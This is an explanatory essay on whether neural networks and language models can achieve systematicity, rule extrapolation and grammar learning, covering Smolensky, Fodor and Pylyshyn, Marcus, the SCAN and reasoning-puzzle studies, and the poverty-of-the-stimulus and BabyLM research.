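The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that connectionists had to explain systematicity, but thought they could do it without copying a symbolic program. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he showed how to bind a value to a variable using only patterns of activity. He called the variable a role, such as lover or beloved, and the value its filler, such as John or Mary. Each role and filler is a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity of a group of units.

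Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (1, 1) and the beloved role is (1, −1). To make John the lover, we multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the lover vector. The result, called a tensor product, is (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1), or (1, 1, 2, 2). We do the same for Mary and the beloved role, then add the two results.

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
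| Lover | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Beloved | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, so four units are enough to represent the two thoughts differently. Adding John's vector to Mary's alone would have given (4, 3) for both.

To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), we split the numbers into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). For each pair, we multiply by the lover vector (1, 1), add the products and halve the total. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is John. Using the beloved vector (1, −1) gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the beloved is (3, 1), which is Mary.

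This works because the role vectors are at right angles, so the unwanted name cancels out. Smolensky proved that a slightly more general calculation lets a network recover every filler exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles, so adding a third role, for "loves", would require vectors of at least three numbers. If there are too many roles for the number of units, the recovered fillers start to mix with one another. When role vectors are chosen at random, a network can hold only so many roles before this interference is as strong as the right answer. That limit grows with the square root of the number of role units, so a hundred times as many units can hold about ten times as many roles.

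Smolensky's vectors would hold the structure of a sentence, and his network would process them by weighing many soft constraints at once. He thought that a network that instead applied symbolic rules one after another would be "just as brittle" as symbolic programs.

Fodor and McLaughlin replied to him in 1990 that the vector (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain John's vector in the way that the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". The numbers in the sum determine what the network does next, while John's vector appears only if something calculates it. They also argued that the architecture has to guarantee systematicity. A network designed to use tensor products can represent both thoughts, but connectionism does not require a network to have this design.

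The objection about missing parts is the weaker one. Smolensky had shown that a network's connections can recover the vector for John, so that vector can affect what the network does next. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini used Smolensky's scheme to argue that networks can explain systematicity without implementing a symbolic architecture.

The demand for a law is harder to meet. Hadley, a researcher at Simon Fraser University, doubted that any existing connectionist system would satisfy it if Smolensky's did not. But symbolic systems don't fully satisfy it either, since a designer could add a rule that only John may fill the lover slot. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the 1988 argument but accept this point. They reply that a symbolic system is systematic unless someone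 adds a rule to prevent it, whereas a network needs extra design to be systematic.

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Smolensky built the combining structure in by hand. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested whether a network would learn one from examples. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.

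They tried 180 versions of the encoder-decoder network, the type that also learned the English past tense, and trained each version five times for every test. The table shows the best average accuracy on commands left out of training.

| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
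| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the test on random commands, one network got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of the full set, which shows that the networks were not just memorising the commands they were trained on.

In the "jump" test, the network saw the single word "jump" many times, and saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but it could not carry out "jump twice". It had seen the action JUMP only as the response to that one word, whereas it had seen the action for "turn left" in many sequences, because that action also occurs in commands such as "walk left". Lake and Baroni also measured how similar the network's internal representations of commands were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73. The closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network had not learned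 that "jump" was the same kind of word as the other verbs.

Lake and Baroni themselves raised the objection that the network might have had no way of knowing how to use "jump" in combinations, so they added some to the training. The network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right after training with eight different ones, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had grasped the rule for "twice" should not need so many examples to apply it to one more verb.

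The longer commands used only familiar words and constructions. The networks tended to stop too early. Telling the best one how many actions to produce raised its score from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still made many errors.

Even in the successful "turn left" test, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said human minds don't have this kind of gap.

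Lake and Baroni found a similar problem in a small translation experiment. They trained a network on English and French sentences, including a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective. They then tested it on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when the adjective was "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

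These results support the claim that networks can be systematic but don't have to be, since similar networks did well or badly depending on which combinations they were trained on. They don't show that every network must fail. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed the problem with new tests of the same type of network. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a later test in which convolutional networks, a different design, did better on SCAN but still made unsystematic errors.

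### Training a network to recombine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the network's training instead of adding symbolic machinery. They gave a standard transformer a long series of small languages to learn. In each language, some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "fep" meant a red circle and "blicket" meant "three times", then "fep blicket" meant three red circles.

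For each exercise, a program invented a new set of meanings. The network received some instructions with their answers and one new instruction to work out, all in a single input. Memorising what "fep" meant was useless, because the word would mean something else in another exercise. To reduce its errors, the network had to get better at working out meanings from the examples and combining them. This approach is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the final test the researchers kept the weights fixed, so the network could learn the new meanings only from its input.

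They also gave the test to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then responded to ten new instructions. Their answers were exactly correct 80.7% of the time, and many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving one circle for each word. Perfect scores are therefore too strict a standard for comparing networks with people. The result does not refute the claim that human thought is systematic, because the participants had to work out several rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, and a person can fail at that and still be able to think that Mary loves John.

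The most systematic of the trained networks got 82.4% right when its answers were sampled from the probabilities it assigned, and 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. It also made human-like mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers had included such mistakes in its training at roughly the rate people made them.

The same method brought the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test below 1%. For this test, the researchers repeatedly swapped the meanings of words of the same type during training, so the network, unlike earlier ones, had practice with changing verb meanings. The tests covered new words and combinations, but not new kinds of sentence structure.

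Goodale and Mascarenhas further tested the version of the 2023 network trained only on correct answers. They generated 100 new instructions in the language from the human experiment and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

One of the instructions the network failed on was very similar to one it could follow. Suppose blue is the new colour, which the network has seen only on its own. It could follow the pattern "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice", for which the correct answer is three blue circles, followed by red, blue and red. It gave this answer for only 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a second possible reading of the instruction also counts. Its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and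 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour does not affect the rule.

The network had been trained on rules that produced two to eight circles. It could not learn to repeat a circle nine times or just once. Repeating it once is the simple copying rule in Marcus's argument about networks. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that produced four circles, those networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training included shorter and longer outputs.

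The researchers did not test people on these new instructions, so the comparison is incomplete. It would still be surprising if someone who could repeat a circle three or five times could not learn to repeat it four times. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt and Wüst (2025) also concluded that meta-learning systems can do such tasks only under narrow conditions, if at all.

A large language model gets much broader practice because its training text contains a vast number of word combinations. Like the 2023 network, it can also learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 still scored only 58% on the coloured-circle task in Lake and Baroni's own tests. But GPT-4 had not been trained for this task, as the specialised network had, and newer models are much more capable, so the score is weak evidence of what language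 models can do in 2026. A high score on SCAN would also be hard to interpret now, because its commands and answers have been public for years and may be in a model's training text.

### Guaranteed or only frequent?

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted that networks could behave systematically but asked why minds always do. If a language had only four sentences, "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary", a mind could store them as a list and never make a mistake. But the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences rather than just three.

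Training could be part of the answer. In ordinary language, the same names appear as both lover and beloved, and in similar pairs of roles with thousands of other verbs. A learner that uses one representation of John in all these places can apply what it learns from one sentence to many others. Training would then tend to produce systematic networks, though it would not guarantee them. Explaining the evidence about people does not clearly require a guarantee, because either a very strong tendency or a strict law would explain why nobody has met a person who can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John.

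Lake and Baroni suggested that children might get something like the network's training from the many tasks they practise. But the adults in their experiment learned an unfamiliar language without special preparation, while the network failed on rules slightly outside its training. If practice explains human systematicity, it must produce much broader skills in people than it did in this network.

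The difference between a guarantee and a strong tendency matters less for forecasts of machine intelligence, because a machine that almost always combines ideas correctly can be useful and intelligent even if its architecture doesn't rule out failures.

A network that learns to combine ideas also doesn't have to be implementing symbols. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) introduces a measure of how closely a network's representation of a phrase matches one composed from the representations of its parts. The match can be approximate, so a network can have some compositional structure without behaving exactly like a symbolic program. The 2023 network is a likely example. It often combined words correctly, but unlike a program applying the rules to symbols, it did not do equally well with yellow and green. Smolensky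 similarly thought that in human language, symbolic rules only approximate what the underlying network does.

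## Can a network apply a rule outside the range of its training examples?

A rule such as "the output equals the input" covers cases that nobody has tried. In the late 1990s Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks then popular as models of the mind could not learn such a rule from examples. They could apply what they learned only to inputs made of features that had appeared in training. People are not limited in this way, so he concluded that the mind must have variables and operations that work on any value a variable can take.

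The failure was real, but whether a network fails this way depends on how its designer codes the inputs. With a different code, ordinary networks have learned to recognize sameness in completely new items. Large language models easily copy words they have never seen, and the leading ones have overcome several failures that critics reported in 2024 and 2025. They can still fail when they must apply a rule exactly over thousands of steps.

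### Copying even numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy every one. A network trained on only the even numbers got the odd ones wrong, changing their last digit to 0. Adding units or layers or changing the order of the examples made no difference.

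Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), gives a version with four digits. The training examples are:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Asked for the output that goes with 1111, people say 1111. The network usually gives 1110.

The reason lies in the formula that the standard training method, back-propagation, uses to adjust each connection:

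change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

The learning rate is a fixed number that sets the step size. The fourth input is 0 in every example, so the last factor is 0 for its connections, which makes the whole product 0. Their weights therefore stay at their random starting values.

The fourth output should also be 0 in every example, and training adjusts the weights leading into it until it stays near 0 whatever the other digits are. Its error signal depends only on its own target and output, so it contains no information about the copying that the first three outputs are learning. When the input is 1111, the network outputs 1110.

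In networks like this, all the output units share a layer of units between input and output. Marcus argued that sharing this layer is not enough, because each output unit must still learn separately how to use it.

A person who has grasped that f(x) = x puts 1111 in place of x. The rule doesn't depend on individual digits, so it doesn't matter that the last one has always been 0. But the examples fit the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" equally well, and that rule turns 15 (1111) into 14 (1110).

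Marcus accepted that the network's answer was mathematically sound, but he objected that people don't generalize this way. In modern terms, the network has the wrong inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well.

### Would more experience help?

Marcus used the term "training space" for all the inputs whose features each appeared somewhere in training. The number 1100 is not among the four examples, but it lies inside their training space because each of its digits appears in the same position in at least one of them. The number 1111 lies outside. Marcus claimed that these networks may generalize well inside the training space but cannot extend a rule like copying beyond it.

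Marcus found the same problem in a well-known network by the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next. He trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket". The network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes made no clear prediction. Each word had its own unit, so by the same reasoning, training on 999 words would not help with the thousandth.

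Making the word familiar first, with sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", didn't help. Similarly, when Marcus taught a network to copy all the binary numbers and then to reverse only the even ones, it could not reverse the odd ones. People who see that WXH becomes HXW have no trouble turning SOC into COS.

Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, replied that Marcus was asking networks to detect features they had never been exposed to, which animals can't do either. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Elman was more interested in whether a network could use a known word in a new position. He trained one on sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. Early in training, the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training steps it did,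 because "boy" had otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob".

This ability is useful, but completing "a blicket is a" requires a different one. Many words can follow "the girl talks to", so it is enough to learn that "boy" belongs with the other words for people. "A blicket is a" has only one right answer, which changes with every new word. Elman's comparison with cats is also imperfect, since people can read "blicket", but it does point to an unfairness in the test. People have met the letters and sounds in "blicket" countless times, whereas the network represented the word with a unit that had never been used.

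### What Marcus concluded about variables

Some networks can copy any number, and Marcus did not deny this. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of weight 1 turns 7 into 7 and 3,252 into 3,252. With a weight of 2, it doubles every number. But here the input unit is a variable, its activity is the variable's value, and the connection is an instruction to copy or double. A network with four input units can also copy any number if each input is connected only to the matching output. A computer's copying circuit is wired this way, but training a network on even numbers doesn't produce these connections.

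He therefore thought that a mind must be able to keep variables separate from their values, bind a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and work out from examples how variables are related. He suspected that the brain has registers, which are memory cells that hold a value and can quickly take a new one, along with a stock of basic instructions such as "copy" and "compare". He argued that this machinery must be innate, because the usual training methods could not create it.

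He did not claim this about everything people learn. In one experiment, people learned to correct their aim with a computer mouse after false feedback at one or two places on the screen. The correction faded with distance from those places, as one would expect from a network without variables.

An obvious solution was to represent each word as a pattern across many shared units, so that a new word would consist of familiar features. Marcus answered that some new items will still have new features, and that shared units cause confusion when a network has to represent several things at once. If *a* is 1010, *b* is 1100, *c* is 0011 and *d* is 0101, then *a* and *d* together give the same pattern, 1111, as *b* and *c* together.

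Inferring innate variables from these failures is the weakest part of the argument. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agreed that networks fail when each input unit stands for one item or one property, and supported this with a mathematical argument. But when they represented each item by a list of random numbers instead, ordinary networks trained on some pairs of items learned to tell "same" from "different", even for pairs made entirely of new items. One of these networks could also judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, with no further training.

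Random lists help because every item uses all the input units, so training adjusts all their connections. A new item is then a new combination of values on units that are already trained. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) likewise concludes that success depends on the coding and the training procedure. With some codings and procedures, a learner cannot tell apart two inputs made of letters that were missing from its training.

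Telling same from different requires only a yes-or-no answer, which is easier than producing a new output for every new input. But Geiger and colleagues also got a modified network to produce ABA sequences with new items after training only on correct examples. They objected to treating success at such tasks as proof that a learner uses symbols. Bees can learn to recognize sameness, so by that reasoning they have symbols too, and symbols then can't explain why the task is easy for some species and hard for others.

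### Seven-month-olds and "ga ti ga"

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported in *Science* that infants can learn rules with variables. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Infants who had learned the pattern should look longer when a sentence broke it.

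| Patterns | Looking time, same pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with stricter control of sounds | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that the infants had learned a sequence of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. In the third, both patterns contained an immediate repetition, so infants could not succeed just by noticing one. Elman's network failed the test because it represented each new syllable with a new unit.

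In less than a year, connectionists produced at least nine models of the result, which Marcus reviewed in his book. One by Altmann and Dienes added a layer to Elman's network and froze some of its weights during the test. It learned new sentences faster when they followed the old pattern. But after practice with "wo fe wo", it favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned which syllable came last. Infants instead treated "fe wo wo" as the odd one out.

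Other models succeeded, but Marcus argued that they contained variables without calling them that. Shultz's model had one input unit for each position in the sentence, and coded "ga" as 1, "li" as 3 and "ni" as 7, so each unit was a variable. Seidenberg and Elman trained their model with a separate program that checked whether two syllables were the same. Dominey and Ramus built one version with a register-like memory and one without, and only the version with the memory worked.

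These results are good evidence that some mechanism has to compare syllables regardless of what they are. It is less clear that this comparison amounts to algebra. Critics pointed out that infants might perceive repetition directly, as they perceive loudness, and then learn statistics about it. They also noted that a network can learn overlapping internal representations for completely different inputs. Infants could have learned such representations from seven months of hearing speech, but the networks in these tests had no comparable experience.

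Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, later repeated the experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds on average when the pattern was the same and 6.60 seconds when it was different. The syllables were synthetic English, which may have been strange to Dutch infants, and two of the laboratories had technical faults, but none of the four found a difference close to the original one. An earlier analysis of more than 60 experiments had found an overall effect, but also signs that failed experiments were going unpublished.

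*ManyBabies 3* was much larger, with 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, and used new syllables. It found strong evidence of no effect, and neither age nor hearing several languages made a difference. *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* followed 86 of these infants over six months and again found no evidence of rule learning.

The 1999 study is now weak evidence that people have variables from the start, although a lack of difference in looking times doesn't prove that infants can't learn the pattern. Marcus's claim about adults is better supported. Nam and McClelland gave adults a short tutorial on an abstract reasoning task and explained their mistakes. Unlike a typical neural network, the adults could then apply what they had learned outside the range of the examples. This is striking because McClelland helped to build the past-tense network of 1986. But adults bring years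 of language and schooling to such a task, so the fairer comparison is with a network that has already learned a great deal.

### Familiar problems with altered details

Large language models are networks of that kind, and they easily complete "a blicket is a". They split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that are common in their training text, and a mechanism called attention lets them copy those pieces from earlier in the text. Critics therefore looked for Marcus's problem in tasks where a model seems to have learned the procedure but has to apply it to unfamiliar values.

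In 2024 researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test based on a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. Because models might have seen the originals in training, the researchers turned them into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. A model that has learned the procedure should do equally well on every version. But scores varied from one version to another and were usually lower than on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

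The researchers also added irrelevant remarks. In a problem about how many kiwis a man had picked over three days, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

The results with altered numbers are less convincing than the kiwi result. The strongest models lost little accuracy, scores on a limited number of questions vary by chance, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Pupils also make mistakes when a problem includes irrelevant facts, since teachers seldom include them for no reason, but a kiwi's size clearly doesn't affect the count. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has probably matched the wording to problems in which a number mentioned late must be subtracted from the total. Such remarks no longer cause these errors in the leading models, which have since been trained to work through a problem before answering.

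### The dispute over reasoning models

In June 2025 another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length, on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure solves it for any number of disks, but *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take seven moves, ten take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

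The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not acquired a general ability to reason.

Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied that the design of the tests was at fault. The models had to list every move, and for the tallest towers the list exceeded their output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one. The researchers had also counted models as failing a river-crossing puzzle in cases that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

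Even without a limit on space, a collapse in the score doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. Suppose it makes 99.9% of its moves correctly. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, the chance is practically zero. Telling the model the procedure would not help much with occasional slips. A person would probably also slip somewhere in 32,767 moves, but could notice the mistake and go back.

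Later tests partly support both sides. When researchers in Spain repeated the river puzzle with only solvable versions, reasoning models solved even very large ones. The models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at moderate heights even when they could work in stages, so lack of space did not fully explain the failures. In November 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant got language models to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. An ordinary program kept track of the disks, requested one move at a time and accepted a move only when enough attempts produced it. The models could apply the rule to any position, but they lacked reliable memory and repetition, which the program supplied.

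### A wider range or no limit?

A huge training set covers a wider range, so fewer inputs contain anything new. A network can then appear to have a general rule when it has only seen most of the cases. Training on that much data could also lead a network to learn operations, such as copying, that work on any item they receive. Marcus's simulations do not rule out this second possibility, since they used small networks with a separate unit for each digit or word.

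Adding longer numbers is a good test of whether a network can apply a rule beyond its training examples, because no training set can include numbers of every length. Transformers trained to add short numbers usually fail on much longer ones. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues gave a transformer an extra signal that marked each digit's place within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it could add 100-digit numbers with few errors. The improvement came from a better representation that people designed, not from more examples. The transformer's range was still limited, whereas an ordinary addition program is limited only by memory.

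A language model can also write that program and run it, and then the sum is exact at any practical length. Marcus would count this in his favour, because the program manipulates symbols. He put the chance that AI would need symbol manipulation "as part of the mix" at 80% in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* But the network learned to program from examples and then wrote the rule itself, with variables that apply to numbers it has never seen.

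## How much must be built in before a learner can acquire language?

Children who grow up among English speakers learn much the same grammar, although each child hears a different and limited sample of sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of what human languages are like. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and Steven Pinker popularized it in *The Language Instinct* (1994).

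Language models start with no rules of grammar, and their success shows that a learner can get grammar from text. The evidence only partly supports the claim that a learner can get it from what a child hears, because networks trained on child-sized amounts of language learn some of the disputed rules but do worse than children on others. There is little evidence that children learn grammar in the same way as the models.

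### Chomsky's argument

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" A child who hears only simple pairs like this could settle on either of two rules, which give different results for "The man who is tall is happy".

| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Move the first "is" to the front | Is the man who tall is happy? |
| Move the "is" of the main clause to the front | Is the man who is tall happy? |

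The first rule needs only the order of the words. The second is correct, but to use it a child must group words into phrases and recognize that "who is tall" is part of the phrase about the man.

Questions that reveal the right rule are rare. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that such questions make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, and they found 0.22% in their own collection of text. Adults also rarely tell children which questions are ungrammatical.

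In a 1987 experiment, children aged from about three to four and a half got 38% of questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" right, and older children, up to almost six, got 80%. Their mistakes were typically of the form "Is the man who is tall is happy?", not "Is the man who tall is happy?", which moving the first "is" would produce.

Chomsky reasoned that if the evidence fits several rules and children still reliably choose the same one, something other than the evidence must guide them. He thought this guide was an innate bias specific to language, which he called universal grammar.

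Two steps in this argument are open to question. First, a child can hear many examples of a rare kind of sentence. If a child hears ten million words in five-word sentences, 0.1% of those sentences is 2,000 examples. Other sentences also provide indirect evidence. From "I saw the man who is tall" and "The man who is tall left", a child can learn that "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit, which is a reason to prefer the second rule. Second, even if the child needs a bias, it might be a general tendency to organize things into groups within groups, which would also be useful outside language.

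### What Gold proved

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold put the problem into mathematical form. He treated a language as a set of strings. A learner receives strings from the set one at a time, in any order, and every string in the set eventually appears. Nobody tells it which strings are not in the language. After each string the learner guesses a language, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the right one.

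Suppose the possible languages are L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa} and so on, plus L∞, which contains every string of a's. Suppose some learner can learn them all. An opponent can repeat "a" until the learner guesses L₁, then add "aa" and repeat both strings until it guesses L₂, then add "aaa", and so on. Every string of a's eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of L∞. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on L∞, which contradicts the assumption that it can learn them all.

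The theorem shows that if a collection includes all finite languages and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every language in it from examples alone.

Gold's theorem shows that a learner must rule out some possibilities in advance or get better information. It does not prove that grammar is innate, because what the learner rules out need not be specific to language. For example, a learner that always guesses the smallest language containing everything it has heard will learn each finite language L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and will fail only on L∞, the infinite language that contains them all.

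Gold's conditions are also harsher than a child's. No opponent chooses the order of the sentences a child hears, and some kinds of sentence are much more common than others. So if a child has heard a million sentences and none of a certain kind, that kind is probably ungrammatical. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner favouring simpler grammars can identify the right one from a large class of probabilistic grammars, if its examples are drawn at random from the language.

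### Grammar from text

Researchers usually test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

Yang and colleagues built such a test from four rules that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. The first is the question rule. The second concerns "islands", phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The third is binding, which explains why "The boy said the girl likes herself" is fine but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not. The fourth governs "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

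OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine parts of the test and over 95% on seven of them.

This kind of test is easier than judging a sentence on its own, which people can do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report this objection in their review of the field, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Earlier models also missed some exceptions to the rule about islands. English speakers accept "Which report did you file without reading?", although the missing object of "reading" is inside an island, but a 2024 study found that the models it tested did not handle such sentences properly.

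Even so, people now hold long, fluent conversations with language models, which would hardly be possible without a good command of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) add in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that researchers have found grammatical structure inside these models and shown that changing it changes the output.

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. The models do refute the claim that no learner could acquire English grammar from examples without innate grammatical rules, but they do not show that a learner can do without biases. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, early networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. When a later experiment used the same data with a different and more realistic training objective, the networks learned the rule based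 on phrases. The way a network is trained can therefore give it a useful bias, even if nobody has built any grammar into it.

### The amount a child hears

In the 2022 debate on Aaronson's blog, Pinker contrasted children, who "get pretty good after 3 years", with GPT-3, which was trained on half a trillion words. Saying that many words aloud without a break would take about 10,000 years.

Nobody talks to a child continuously, so the gap in words is even larger than the gap in years. Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. GPT-3's training text was about 8,000 to 80,000 times as long, and developers now typically train models on trillions of words.

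Yang and colleagues tested whether networks could manage with less. They trained small transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech and the rest simple written text. They removed every sentence that directly demonstrated one of the disputed rules, so the networks had only indirect evidence. A further training set of 100 million words, roughly what a young teenager has heard, kept such sentences. For comparison, they tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The table gives the percentage of pairs each network got right.

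| Training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7 | 68.2 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| 30 million words | 54.7 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| 50 million words | 53.8 | 72.2 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| 100 million words | 51.9 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-2 | 78.7 | 95.1 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

The networks learned a good deal about syntactic islands and "wanna" from about as many words as a child hears. GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because the word is rare in written text.

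The networks did worst on questions, Chomsky's own example, where their scores stayed close to chance and did not rise with more data. Yang and colleagues take the scores at 10 to 50 million words, which are significantly above 50%, as evidence that the networks had picked up some sentence structure. But a much simpler program, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored between 57% and 61% on the same questions and beat the transformers at every size. A score of 55% is therefore not evidence that a network has learned how phrases fit together.

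The transformers scored 73% on binding after training on 100 million words, while children of about six scored 89% in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the children had to act out sentences or judge them in other ways, whereas the transformers only had to assign probabilities. It still suggests that children learn more from fewer words.

Restoring the removed sentences made no consistent difference. This weakens the claim that learners depend on rare, decisive examples, but it also means adding more such examples would not obviously close the gap.

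The researchers then gave the networks different biases. They trained some first on an artificial language of nested brackets, pushed others to attend to words close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, and made others concentrate on recent words early in training. Most of these changes improved general grammar scores, but none improved performance on all four disputed rules. The push towards grammatical structure helped with questions and binding, so a bias that helps with one rule may do little for another.

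### The BabyLM contest

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on amounts realistic for a child generally remain below human level on grammar tests.

A child hears each sentence once, but the contest's first two rounds let a model go through its text any number of times. Since 2025 the maximum has been ten, which still lets a model in the larger category process a billion words. The organizers defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is an unproven assumption about how children learn grammar.

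The text is often unlike a child's experience too. Only about 10% of the training text for the 2024 winner was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used none. The 2025 model learned by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides, whereas a child hears speech in order and cannot look ahead. As training went on, the procedure hid fewer of the words the model could easily predict.

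Training models on simple sentences before complicated ones has not consistently helped, though it seems closer to how children learn. Transcripts of speech to children have not proved clearly better than other training text. The winning methods get more from limited data, but they are not evidence about how children learn language.

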